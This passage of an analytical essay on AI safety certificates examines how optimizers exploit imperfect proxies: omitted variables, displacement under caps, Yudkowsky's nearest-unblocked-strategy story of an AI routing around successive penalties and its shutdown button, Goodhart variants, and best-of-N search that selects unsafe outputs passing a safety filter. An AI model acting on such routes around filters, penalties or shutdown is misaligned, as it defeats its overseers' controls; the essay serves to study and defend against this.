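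The reply is decisive for a variable that nobody can measure or nobody has thought of, but weaker when measurement is possible but expensive. For example, a company could survey its users' well-being twice a year, even if it could not do so after every change to the feed. Whether two surveys a year are enough depends on how much the optimizer can change in six months.

### Counting every attribute at the wrong rate

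Measuring everything would not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose values pass a test of similarity to human values and which then optimize the world with increasing power. It defines an optimizer as any rule that takes a value function, a starting probability for each state and a level of power, and returns new probabilities. At zero power the probabilities do not change. As power grows, the expected value never falls and approaches the highest possible value, and the probability concentrates on states close to that value. One example is an agent that drafts plans at random and keeps the best one, with each draft after the first adding to its power.

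A proxy is catastrophic in their sense if every such optimizer, from every starting point, eventually reduces human value to its lowest level. In a weaker version, human value only has to fall to some chosen level or below.

One of Cross and colleagues' tests ensures that the agent values every attribute that humans value and always prefers more of each. The agent may still trade one attribute for another at a different rate than humans would. The frontier consists of the feasible combinations in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible combinations are bounded, then for each combination on the frontier there is a proxy that passes the test and leads every optimizer to that combination. Human value can therefore fall as low as it is at the worst point on the frontier.

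One example is a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals. It has reliable data on the number of meals and on customer satisfaction, and it values both. Under one of the proxies that pass the test, the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The recommendation example shows how much the rates can matter. Suppose the proxy counts all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others. The optimizer ends at about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a true utility of 10.3, well below the 14.1 that resulted from leaving two attributes out.

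An agent that passes the test will at least not waste resources. Human value can fall to its lowest feasible level, rather than just the lowest on the frontier, only if the set of feasible combinations has a shape that Cross and colleagues call not very natural.

### One disagreement in a million

Another test compares the agent's values with human values state by state. Cross and colleagues consider a world with N states, each with a human value between 0 and 1, and suppose that training limits the share of states on which the agent disagrees with humans. If humans do not rate all states the same and rate none of them 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the permitted share is at least 1/N, which allows disagreement on one state. The proxy copies the human values everywhere except at the worst state, which it rates 1.

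If humans rate M of the N states as perfect, and their ratings take at least three different values, the threshold is (M + 1)/N. A catastrophic proxy must also lower the rating of every perfect state, because otherwise an optimizer could settle on one of them. With a million states, 1,000 of them perfect, training would have to keep disagreement below 0.1001% to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

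Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. Humans want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they crash. The agent agrees with humans about three of the four outcomes. The probabilities in the table follow from one of the optimizers that Cross and colleagues describe. It multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(λ × the agent's value), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here λ is the optimizer's power, and all four outcomes start equally likely.

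| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | practically 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% | 99.3% |

Each additional switch doubles the number of states, so 20 switches give more than a million. Agreement on all but one would not rule out a crash. Cross and colleagues find that in a continuous world no such test is strict enough, even one that ignores small differences. A catastrophic proxy can follow human values almost everywhere and spike narrowly at the worst state.

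These results establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show how likely training is to produce one. The spike looks contrived, and it gives the worst state the highest score, so the construction assumes premise 4 of the argument about certificates.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address likelihood more directly by treating the true objective and the environment as random. They prove that if an objective carries too little information about the true one, a fully capable agent pursuing it will, on average, produce results below a safety threshold. A safe objective has to identify a vast number of acceptable outcomes, because any particular one is rarely attainable. Their main theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, though real preferences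 are more regular. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but still treats the groups as independent. They also prove that a suitably limited agent can do better with an imperfect objective than with none.

### What carries over to certificates

These theorems are about objectives, whereas a certificate limits the states that the optimizer may enter. A variable missing from the objective can therefore still be safe if the certificate constrains it.

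Suppose a certificate guarantees that diversity in the recommendation example never falls below 3, while the proxy still counts only revenue and engagement. The optimizer then ends with diversity at exactly 3, well-being at 0, and revenue and engagement at about 6.7 each. This follows from the second step in the proof of Theorem 1, which lowers an attribute the proxy omits. The certificate stops this step from lowering diversity below 3 but doesn't limit how far it lowers well-being.

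Theorem 1 therefore applies to a variable that both the objective and the certificate omit and that competes with something the objective counts. Without that competition, the omitted variable may stay the same or improve. For example, an agent that stores the answers it has fetched saves its own processor time and sends fewer requests to the other company's service. Pressure to finish more tasks would then reduce the load on that service, although neither the objective nor the certificate includes it.

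Adding the variable to the objective helps only if its weight is large enough, as the restaurant example suggests. If the objective subtracts a thousandth of a task for each request, but the request adds a hundredth of a task, the agent will send the request. The load then still grows, even though the objective includes it.

Whether the agent with the two quotas gains by sending extra requests depends on how the other service divides its capacity among customers. If the service answers requests in order of arrival, an agent that sends more of them gets a larger share of the answers, and the other customers wait longer. Their share is then an omitted attribute that competes with the agent's tasks, so the agent can make the exchange in the proof. If the service gives each customer a fixed share, requests beyond that share only lengthen the agent's own queue and finish no additional tasks.

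## When a constraint moves pressure onto what it does not cover

Displacement occurs when a certificate makes an optimizer use an omitted variable more. For example, an agent that runs out its quota of processor time may start sending requests to fetch answers that it would otherwise have computed. If an agent instead sends more requests because that lets it finish more tasks, it will do so with or without quotas, and a certificate that omits requests fails to prevent the increase but doesn't cause it.

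None of the five premises requires displacement. But where it occurs, a stricter certificate can be more dangerous than a looser one, and the system's behavior before the certificate becomes a poor guide to its behavior afterward.

### What happens when the cap is lowered

Let x be a variable in the certificate's model and z one the model omits. The certificate keeps x at or below a cap c, so h = c − x. The optimizer picks the x and z that give the highest score r(x, z). Let r_z be the rate at which the score rises with z, r_zz the rate at which r_z changes as z grows, and r_xz the rate at which r_z changes as x grows.

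Suppose the optimizer would like more x than the cap allows, so it sets x = c. Nothing limits z, so it raises z until a further increase no longer improves the score. The value it settles on, z*, satisfies

r_z(c, z*) = 0

If the operator moves the cap slightly, z* has to move too, or the equation no longer holds. A unit of change in c alters r_z by r_xz, and a unit of change in z* alters it by r_zz. The two effects have to cancel:

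r_xz + r_zz · dz*/dc = 0, and therefore dz*/dc = −r_xz / r_zz

At a maximum of this kind r_zz is negative, so dz*/dc has the same sign as r_xz. If r_xz is negative, more x makes z less useful, so the two are substitutes and lowering the cap raises z. If r_xz is positive, they are complements and lowering the cap lowers z. If r_xz is zero, the cap has no effect on z, and any harm from z would have happened without it.

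The formula describes small changes. For a large cut in the cap, the direction is certain only if r_xz keeps the same sign throughout the cut.

### The same cap with opposite results

Let x be the agent's processor time and z the load it puts on the other company's service, both in arbitrary units. The service starts to build a queue when z exceeds 2.5.

Suppose first that the agent can either compute an answer or fetch it, which makes x and z substitutes. Its score is

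r = 10(x + z) − (x + z)²/2 − z²/2

The first two terms depend on the total number of answers, each of which adds less than the one before. The last term is the penalty for waiting for the service. Without a cap, the agent computes everything itself, at x = 10 and z = 0. Under a cap of 4, r_z is 6 − 2z, so the agent chooses z = 3 and causes a queue. Its score falls from 50 to 41. Without the requests it would have fallen to 32, so they recover half of the loss caused by the cap.

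Now suppose that the agent needs processor time to make use of the data it fetches, which makes x and z complements. Its score is

r = 10x − x²/2 + xz − z²

Without a cap, the agent chooses x = 20 and z = 10, four times the load at which a queue begins. Under a cap of 4, r_z is 4 − 2z, which is zero at z = 2, so the agent chooses z = 2 and no queue forms.

In both cases r_zz is −2, while r_xz is −1 for the substitutes and 1 for the complements. Lowering a binding cap by one unit therefore adds half a unit of load for the substitutes and removes half a unit for the complements.

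| Cap on x | Load z, substitutes | Load z, complements |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |

Lowering the cap from 6 to 4 for extra safety creates a queue in the middle column and prevents one in the right-hand column. The proof that x stays under the cap is correct in every row.

With substitutes, tests of the uncapped agent cannot show the harm, because the load is zero in every run, no matter how many runs there are or how precisely testers measure z. A rare gap, by contrast, will eventually turn up in enough random tests. An operator might even take the zero readings as a reason to leave the load out of the model, since Brorholt and colleagues' rule of thumb allows designers to omit a variable that always has the same value when the controller acts. To find the harm, testers have to measure z while the agent runs under the cap it will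 have in use.

### Forbidding one behavior after another

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the pressure moves from one whole behavior to another. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, defined in terms of their brain states. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. With more computing power, it begins to plan to give people heroin, and the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. The AI then plans to give people cocaine instead, and later to research a drug that isn't on any list. When the programmers penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans a separate machine to administer heroin, then considers paying humans to do it, and then an advertising campaign. Once it is too capable for anyone to change its goals, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

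The drugs are substitutes. Someone already on heroin gets little further happiness from cocaine, so cocaine becomes worth pursuing only when heroin is unavailable. The replacement also resembles the original, because heroin scored well for its effect on the brain, and other options with the same effect will score nearly as well.

Between rounds of the story, the penalties change, but the AI also becomes smarter and discovers new options. Altering people's brains may produce more happiness than heroin does, in which case the AI would have chosen it without any penalties. A plan is a case of displacement only if the AI adopts it because a better-scoring plan now carries a penalty.

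Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose among strategies that people have approved, rather than among everything they haven't forbidden. This would help against displacement, since the substitutes would start out forbidden too. But the approved strategies need precise descriptions, because "compile code and fetch data" could cover 10 requests per second or 1,000.

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul objects that reasonable people would not build a system that maximizes one thing subject to ad hoc penalties, because such a design would fail for many other reasons. Yudkowsky suggests that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. Paul's objection is a good reason not to rely on a certificate as the only safeguard for a strong optimizer, but it does not make optimization pressure less likely to shift to the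 variables a safety filter omits once somebody has put one on such a system.

A related article, *patch resistant*, uses that label for any difficulty that would reappear elsewhere after a simple fix. Such a difficulty may still be solvable. The article traces most alleged cases to one of two causes. Sometimes the unwanted behavior is useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI that can achieve more by staying switched on has a reason to get around its shutdown button, and if one way is blocked, it has the same reason to try another. In other cases, the desired behavior is too complex for a simple rule to describe. Simple rules then leave many gaps, which exist whether or not the rules push the system toward them.

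One historical example is Eurisko, a program that designed fleets for a naval war game. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, quotes an account by Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat. The game's rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, and they traded places with damaged ships at the front. In response, the organizers slowed this exchange from 1982 on. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, and in one of the new ones a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. Sinking a damaged ship could plausibly substitute for swapping it out, since both keep it from holding back the rest of the fleet. But this is a single anecdote from the program's creator, and nobody ran the old and new rules side by side to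 isolate the cause.

### Learning what the patches have in common

Armstrong asks whether a system could learn the general rule behind a series of patches. In one example, a cleaning robot hurries and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. Armstrong wants the robot to infer from the patches that it should break no vases at all. In a harder version, the rules forbid vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, and Armstrong hopes a system could infer from them that it should not imprison small children. Armstrong leaves open whether a system could do this without simply learning to manipulate the humans.

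The post's general argument assumes that the behaviors are substitutes. If a system attempted a behavior, that behavior probably scored well, so similar behaviors probably score well too. The vase example doesn't fit this assumption. The robot breaks vases because it is in a hurry, and would have broken the blue vase even if nobody had mentioned white ones, so r_xz is about zero. The two behaviors could even be complements. If the robot cannot tell colors apart until it is close, it may slow down near every vase, and the rule about white vases then protects the blue ones too.

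In the two-variable example, learning the general rule would mean inferring from the cap on x that the operator wants to limit x + z. Under a cap of 4 on the sum, the agent with substitutes goes back to z = 0, because a computed answer is worth as much as a fetched one and requires no waiting.

One commenter expects neural networks to generalize in this way without special effort, because training tends to find simple, smooth functions, and a rule about vases is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another replies that this works only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward is that it comes from pressing the button. A processor quota has the same problem, because "Use at most 4 units" fits everything the agent has seen of the quota and is simpler than a rule about burdens on other people's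 machines. Judging by a later exchange in the comments, Armstrong no longer really agrees with the post, but does not say which parts.

A further objection is that sensible people do not write such narrow patches. A grandfather whose grandchild breaks a white vase while sweeping the shop might teach the child a safer way to sweep. In the derivation's terms, this constrains a complement of the harms. Wild sweeping contributes to every kind of breakage, so limiting it reduces them all. An operator could similarly limit the agent's total network traffic instead of its processor time. But to choose such a variable, the operator has to know enough about the possible harms to see what they share.

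### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied the same condition in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider jobs with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. One example is a controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

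Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on tested skills and t₂ the effort on untested ones. The school pays w for each unit of t₁ but cannot measure t₂. Let C(t₁, t₂) be the burden of this effort on the teacher, such as time and fatigue. Even without a bonus, teachers put some effort into untested skills, until more would increase C. The calculation for the cap applies here with −C in place of the score, so each extra unit of t₁ changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes additional work on the other harder, as when both compete for the same hours. Paying for test scores then reduces t₂. If teaching one kind of skill makes the other easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and t₂ rises.

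If the test measures t₁ without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay becomes

w = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the school. Suppose these are 3 and 4. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 1, and if it is −0.5, the best rate is 5. Above 0.75 the best rate is negative, although the tested skills are valuable and the test is perfect. A bonus raises the measured task and can reduce something good, while a cap lowers the modeled variable and can increase something bad. Both do their damage when the two variables are substitutes.

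Substitution can be strong enough that the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor renovating a home. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worth nothing. If the burden on the contractor depends only on total effort, any bonus for speed will lead him to put all his effort into speed, so a fixed price is better. This result depends on the contractor doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and dividing it as the owner wishes.

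Another part of the paper describes a constraint that causes no displacement. An employer can ban private activities at work, such as personal phone calls, but cannot measure how long they last. Employees earn a constant rate for each hour they work and continue each private activity until another minute of it is worth less to them than a minute's pay. Banning phone calls does not change that comparison for other activities, so an employee who spent six hours working, one on the phone and one reading the news would work for seven hours and still read the news for one. If pay stopped after six hours of work, some of the freed time would probably go to the news. Similarly, an agent that hits a limit is less likely to turn to an omitted variable if it still has a harmless way to raise its score.

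### Cleaner air and dirtier water

Displacement can be measured under pollution rules because government agencies often record emissions that a given rule does not limit. Under the US Clean Air Act, a county violates the standard for a pollutant when one of its monitors records more than the permitted level. The state then has to reduce the county's air pollution, partly by limiting what industrial plants emit. A plant can comply by installing a wet scrubber, which sprays liquid into the exhaust to trap particles. The particles then leave the plant in liquid waste. One power plant installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped this waste into a river.

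In *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (2016), Matthew Gibson examined plants' reports of toxic emissions from 1992 to 2014. He counted a plant as regulated if it was within 1.07 kilometers of a monitor that had recorded airborne particles above the standard, because plants farther away showed no reduction. Regulated plants cut their particle emissions to air by 38% and increased those to water by 105%. For each regulated plant a firm owned, its plants in counties that met the standard increased their air emissions by 13%, which offset an estimated 57% of the average firm's reduction. The published version, Gibson (2019), reports the same increase for water but an 11% increase at the other plants.

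The standard error of the estimate for water implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to nearly 300%. Moving the distance threshold by 50 or 100 meters in either direction gives estimates between 46% and 90%, most of them too uncertain to rule out no change. The plants emitted roughly six times as much to air as to water on average, so the increase in water pollution was probably smaller in pounds than the reduction in air pollution.

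Earlier studies of the Clean Air Act found little sign of such a shift. Gibson points out that they typically treated every plant in a violating county as regulated, which mixes the few plants that responded with many that did not. When Gibson does the same, the effect on water disappears.

Whether the same kind of limit raises or lowers an omitted variable seems to depend on the industry. Makers of primary metals raised their water emissions by 219% and cut disposal on their own land by 78%. Utilities increased disposal on their own land by 474% and sent 85% less to outside water treatment. Gibson considers these differences only suggestive, because few plants in each industry were regulated.

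Brunel and Johnson (2016), in *Two Birds, One Stone?*, looked for a similar effect on greenhouse gases across US manufacturing and found none. Their estimates are close to zero and fairly precise. The effect could have gone either way, because burning natural gas at a lower temperature reduces local pollution but increases carbon dioxide, switching from oil to natural gas reduces both, and a scrubber affects only local pollution. Gibson's criticism of county-wide comparisons may also apply to their estimates, though they focused on the industries that regulators were most likely to target.

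They also describe a study by Holland of California power plants, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides lowered carbon dioxide emissions, almost entirely because the plants generated less electricity. A limit can therefore reduce an omitted harm just by reducing activity, and r_xz includes this effect along with any switch from one method to another. An agent with too little processor time might fetch a larger share of its answers but send fewer requests overall, because it takes on fewer tasks.

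## Extremal Goodhart and rare failures among approved options

Fitting within the two quotas is a proxy for being harmless. The proxy is good if nearly every ordinary plan that fits is harmless, and a gap is a plan that fits but is harmful. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law.

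Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the name to cases where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants, which *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post by Garrabrant, illustrates with height and skill at basketball:

- In the regressional variant, choosing a high proxy value also chooses a large error in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person is probably not as good as the best player, who is shorter.
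- In the extremal variant, very high proxy values occur under different conditions from ordinary ones. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller might take up basketball because good players are tall.
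- In the adversarial variant, somebody with a different goal takes advantage of the proxy. Aspiring players might lie about their height.

An agent that drafts plans and keeps the best one is only selecting, and selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants.

### The optimizer's curse

In the simplest model of regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study how such noise affects someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

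Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person should expect a disappointment of 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, put it at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, up from the 0.22 they first reported. In that case the person still picks the best option 73% of the time.

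*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who worked on the same problem, says the curse affects the estimate but need not make the decision bad. *Goodhart Taxonomy* likewise advises anyone facing only the regressional variant to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value. An operator in this position would expect too much of the chosen plan, but drafting more plans would still improve the result on average.

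This advice depends on how the errors are distributed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers errors that are independent of the true value. If they follow a bell curve, stronger selection keeps raising the average true value. Errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. If they are, and extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors, very high scores come almost entirely from error. The average true value may then rise at first, but under very strong selection it falls back to that of a random choice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of several reward models, which are trained to score a language model's responses, and found them consistent with light-tailed error.

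A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes extremal Goodhart when objecting that errors are rarely independent of the situation. For example, smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with more lifelike figures than humans.

### Outside the range where the proxy worked

*Goodhart Taxonomy* has an example in which more search first helps and then hurts. The proxy and the goal follow correlated bell curves, but only points within a fixed distance of the origin are possible. If the correlation is 0.8 and the distance is 5 standard deviations, the draw with the highest proxy value out of 100 has a proxy value of about 2.5 and a goal value of about 2. The highest possible proxy value is 5, and the only point that reaches it has a goal value of 0. Even at a proxy value of 4.8, the goal cannot exceed 1.4, although the correlation alone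 would suggest 3.8.

The boundary hardly affects ordinary draws, so it would not show up in data from them. But finding a point with a proxy value above 4.8 would take hundreds of billions of draws, so a strong correlation can hold through a lot of search before the extremal variant appears.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the model approximates it accurately only near the observed cases. Suppose a robot moving at v meters per second needs 0.5v + 0.05v² meters to stop. It needs 0.55 meters at a speed of 1 and 1.2 meters at a speed of 2. A straight line through these two measurements predicts 6.4 meters at a speed of 10, but the robot would need 10 meters. If the objective rewards speed, selection favors the fastest plans, for which the line underestimates stopping distance the most.

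In the second form, a change in regime, the relationship itself differs from one region to another. If M is the proxy and G the goal, Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model is

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. Someone could learn the correct relationship between readings and damage from years of ordinary weather, but that relationship would fail in a storm.

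*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behavior.

### A variable that used to be constant

Suppose that while the operator was choosing the two quotas, every plan in the logs sent fewer than 200 requests per second, so the queue at the other company's service was always empty. The logs support the rule that plans within the quotas are harmless, but they equally support the narrower rule that such plans are harmless as long as the queue stays empty. More logs of the same kind would not help distinguish between these rules, because they would not show what happens when requests start to queue.

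Suppose that plans finishing up to 60 tasks an hour stay below 200 requests per second, while plans finishing more exceed that rate. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, M is the number of tasks and a is 60. If x is 0, y is negative and measures the harm from the queue. An agent that prefers to finish more tasks selects plans that finish more than 60 an hour, for which the operator has no data.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" when an agent discovers a previously constant cause and changes it to raise a metric. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. They treat the effect as a form of causal Goodhart rather than extremal Goodhart. An agent that floods the service on purpose is an example. If the agent only sorts its drafts, the extremal label fits better under a test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which says that causal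 Goodhart disappears when someone picks a case that already has a high proxy value instead of acting to raise the proxy. Here the failure remains, because picking the plan with 1,000 requests per second from a list still overloads the service.

Engineers can also enter a new regime without automated search. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, a panel of engineers concluded that its builders had designed it well to resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind, according to Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* says the panel named excessive flexibility as the principal cause, and adds that engineers understood little about aerodynamic forces. Static forces are a reasonable proxy for the whole effect of wind on a stiff bridge, but not on a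 flexible one, because its deck also moves.

### Approved and safe, approved but unsafe

These categories explain why a proxy can fail at high scores, but not how likely a search is to end in a gap. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) derive bounds on the probability of this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In their procedure, a program draws N options independently from a fixed source, such as a language model answering one prompt. It discards those that fail a learned safety test and returns the remaining option with the highest learned score. If no option passes, it returns nothing.

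Let A be the set of approved options that are safe, and let B be the set of approved options that are unsafe, which are the gaps. Let P_A(t) be the probability that a single draft belongs to A and scores above t, and define P_B(t) the same way for B. Both probabilities are taken over all drafts, including those the test rejects.

Theorem 4.1 rests on two events that settle the outcome:

1. No draft from A scores above t, and at least one from B does. The program then returns a gap.
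2. No draft from B scores above t, and at least one from A does. The program then returns a safe option.

The probability of the first event is

(1 − P_A(t))^N − (1 − P_A(t) − P_B(t))^N

The first term is the probability that no safe draft scores above t. The second term subtracts the cases in which no gap scores above t either. The difference is a lower bound on the probability that the program returns a gap. Swapping A and B gives the probability of the second event, and one minus that probability is an upper bound. Both bounds hold for every t, so one can try different values of t and keep the tightest bounds.

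Suppose t is the highest score any safe option can have, and 1% of drafts are gaps scoring above it. Then P_A(t) is 0 and the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. This is the same calculation as for the thousand plans when gaps outscored everything else.

The bound also holds when some safe options score above t. If 0.1% of drafts are safe options above t and 1% are gaps above t, the program returns a gap at least 57% of the time at N = 100. With the same t, the lower bound falls to 37% at N = 1,000, because a search that long is also likely to find a safe draft above t. Learning what happens in a longer search requires a higher t.

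### When gaps win almost every time

In Theorem 4.2, the threshold t rises with N. The expected number of safe drafts above the threshold is N·P_A(t), and the expected number of gaps above it is N·P_B(t). If, for some sequence of thresholds, the first number goes to zero and the second to infinity as N grows, the probability of returning a gap approaches 1. So if gaps have the heavier upper tail of scores, the returned draft is almost certain to be a gap once N is large enough. The gaps' share of the approved options affects how large N must be.

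When errors follow bell curves, the group with the wider spread has the heavier tail. The best of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the average, so as n grows, the group with the larger σ eventually produces the highest score, even if it is rare and scores worse on average.

Corollary 4.3 shows how little the average error of a safety test reveals about this. It considers a world with only two outputs. One is safe and appears with probability 1 − ε, and the other is a gap and appears with probability ε. Both pass the safety test and both are equally useful, but the learned score rates the gap higher by a small amount ξ. The program returns the gap whenever it appears among the drafts, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. To make this at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

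N = (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

The root-mean-square error of the score, a measure of typical error, is ξ√ε. For the safety test it is τ√ε, where τ is the rating an output needs to pass. Both errors shrink toward zero as the gap becomes rarer. If ε is one in a million and τ is 0.95, the test's error is below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet three million drafts have a 95% chance of reaching the gap.

The average is small because the test is right about the output that appears almost every time. A more accurate score would not help either, because the gap dominates for any positive ξ.

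These proofs assume that the approved set contains unsafe options, but not that the safety test is a learned model, so they apply equally to a certificate that omits a variable. They also assume independent drafts from a fixed source, so they don't cover an agent that revises its plans after seeing their scores. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such an agent might favor gaps more strongly, but they have no results on it.

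### A rare class with noisy scores

Wachi and colleagues first tested the mechanism in a simulation with three classes of output. Safe outputs that pass the test make up 39% of drafts, gaps make up 1%, and the test rejects the other 60%. The base rate of gaps among approved outputs is therefore 2.5%. The true value is 0.8 for safe outputs and 0.2 for gaps. The learned score is the true value plus bell-curve noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for gaps.

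The share of returned outputs that were gaps rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192 drafts, and the average true value fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When a program picked at random among the approved drafts, the share of gaps stayed near the base rate however many drafts it drew.

The wider spread of scores among gaps explains these numbers. Of 8,192 drafts, about 3,200 are safe and approved, and the best of them scores about 1.5. Only about 82 are gaps, but the best of those scores about 2.6. When Wachi and colleagues reduced the noise for gaps to 0.6, the rate at 8,192 drafts fell to 70%. When they reduced it to 0.2, the same as for safe outputs, the rate reached zero by 32 drafts, and more search made the program safer.

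The simulation combines two of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. The errors are ordinary noise, as in the regressional variant. But the highest scores come from a different class than ordinary scores, and past some point more search lowers the true value, as in the extremal variant. The scores keep rising, so nobody would notice the change from the scores alone.

### Two reward models with opposite results

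In a more realistic experiment, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and generated 256 responses to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. They used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, as the safety test, and a reward model called Beaver to rank the responses that passed. A separate model, the HarmBench classifier, labeled which responses were actually unsafe.

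The share of the program's returned responses that were gaps rose from 9.1% with one draft per prompt to 13.4% with 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same, including the responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels. With Skywork, the rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% with more drafts.

The program returns a gap either when no safe response passed the filter or when the best gap outranked the best safe response. The table separates these two cases at 256 drafts and adds a third run, in which Wachi and colleagues used a different filter, ShieldGemma.

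| Filter and reward model | Gaps, 1 draft | Gaps, 256 drafts | No safe response passed | Gap outranked safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With a single draft there is nothing to rank, so the program returns a gap only when it has no other response available. More drafts make it likely that at least one safe response passes, so under either reward model the program returns fewer gaps for lack of a safe alternative. The rest of the rate depends on how the reward model ranks gaps against safe responses. Gaps have the heavier upper tail of scores under Beaver, while safe responses do under Skywork.

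The result reversed even though the same filter approved the same gaps in both runs and the program searched equally hard. Whether search favored gaps depended on how the objective ranked them, which is premise 4. An operator therefore cannot predict from the filter's error rate whether search will favor gaps, and replacing the objective can change the risk even if the filter stays the same. Skywork's result does not guarantee safety at larger N, however, because the tails could cross at scores that 256 drafts rarely reach.

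Even under Beaver, the rate rises only modestly, to about one and a half times the rate for a single draft. The rise with ShieldGemma is smaller, at 2.7 percentage points, with standard errors of about one point on each rate. When both gaps and safe responses passed ShieldGemma's filter, the best gap outranked the best safe response only 35% of the time. Both were present in about 39% of cases, so a reward model that always preferred gaps would have raised the overall rate to roughly 40%.

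These averages can also hide differences between prompts. Theorem 4.2 applies to one prompt at a time. If its condition holds for a tenth of all prompts, the overall failure rate eventually reaches at least 10%, even if search makes the program safer on all the others.

The comparison between the two reward models carries over to safety certificates because it shows that selection can make a fixed set of gaps either more or less likely. The percentages should not be carried over. Llama Guard can misjudge any response, whereas a correct certificate is never wrong about the variables in its model, and its gaps all involve something the model omits. Some of the apparent gaps may also be mistakes by the HarmBench classifier, which is itself a learned model.

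An operator could make the same comparison by inspecting high-scoring approved plans instead of random ones. If the operator expects at least three gaps but at most 0.1 safe plans above some score among N drafts, another result in the paper puts the probability of choosing a gap at 85% or more. If the operator instead expects at least three safe plans and at most 0.05 gaps above that score, the probability of choosing a gap is at most 10%. As with random tests, this works only if the operator measures the omitted variable.

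### More candidates for a robot

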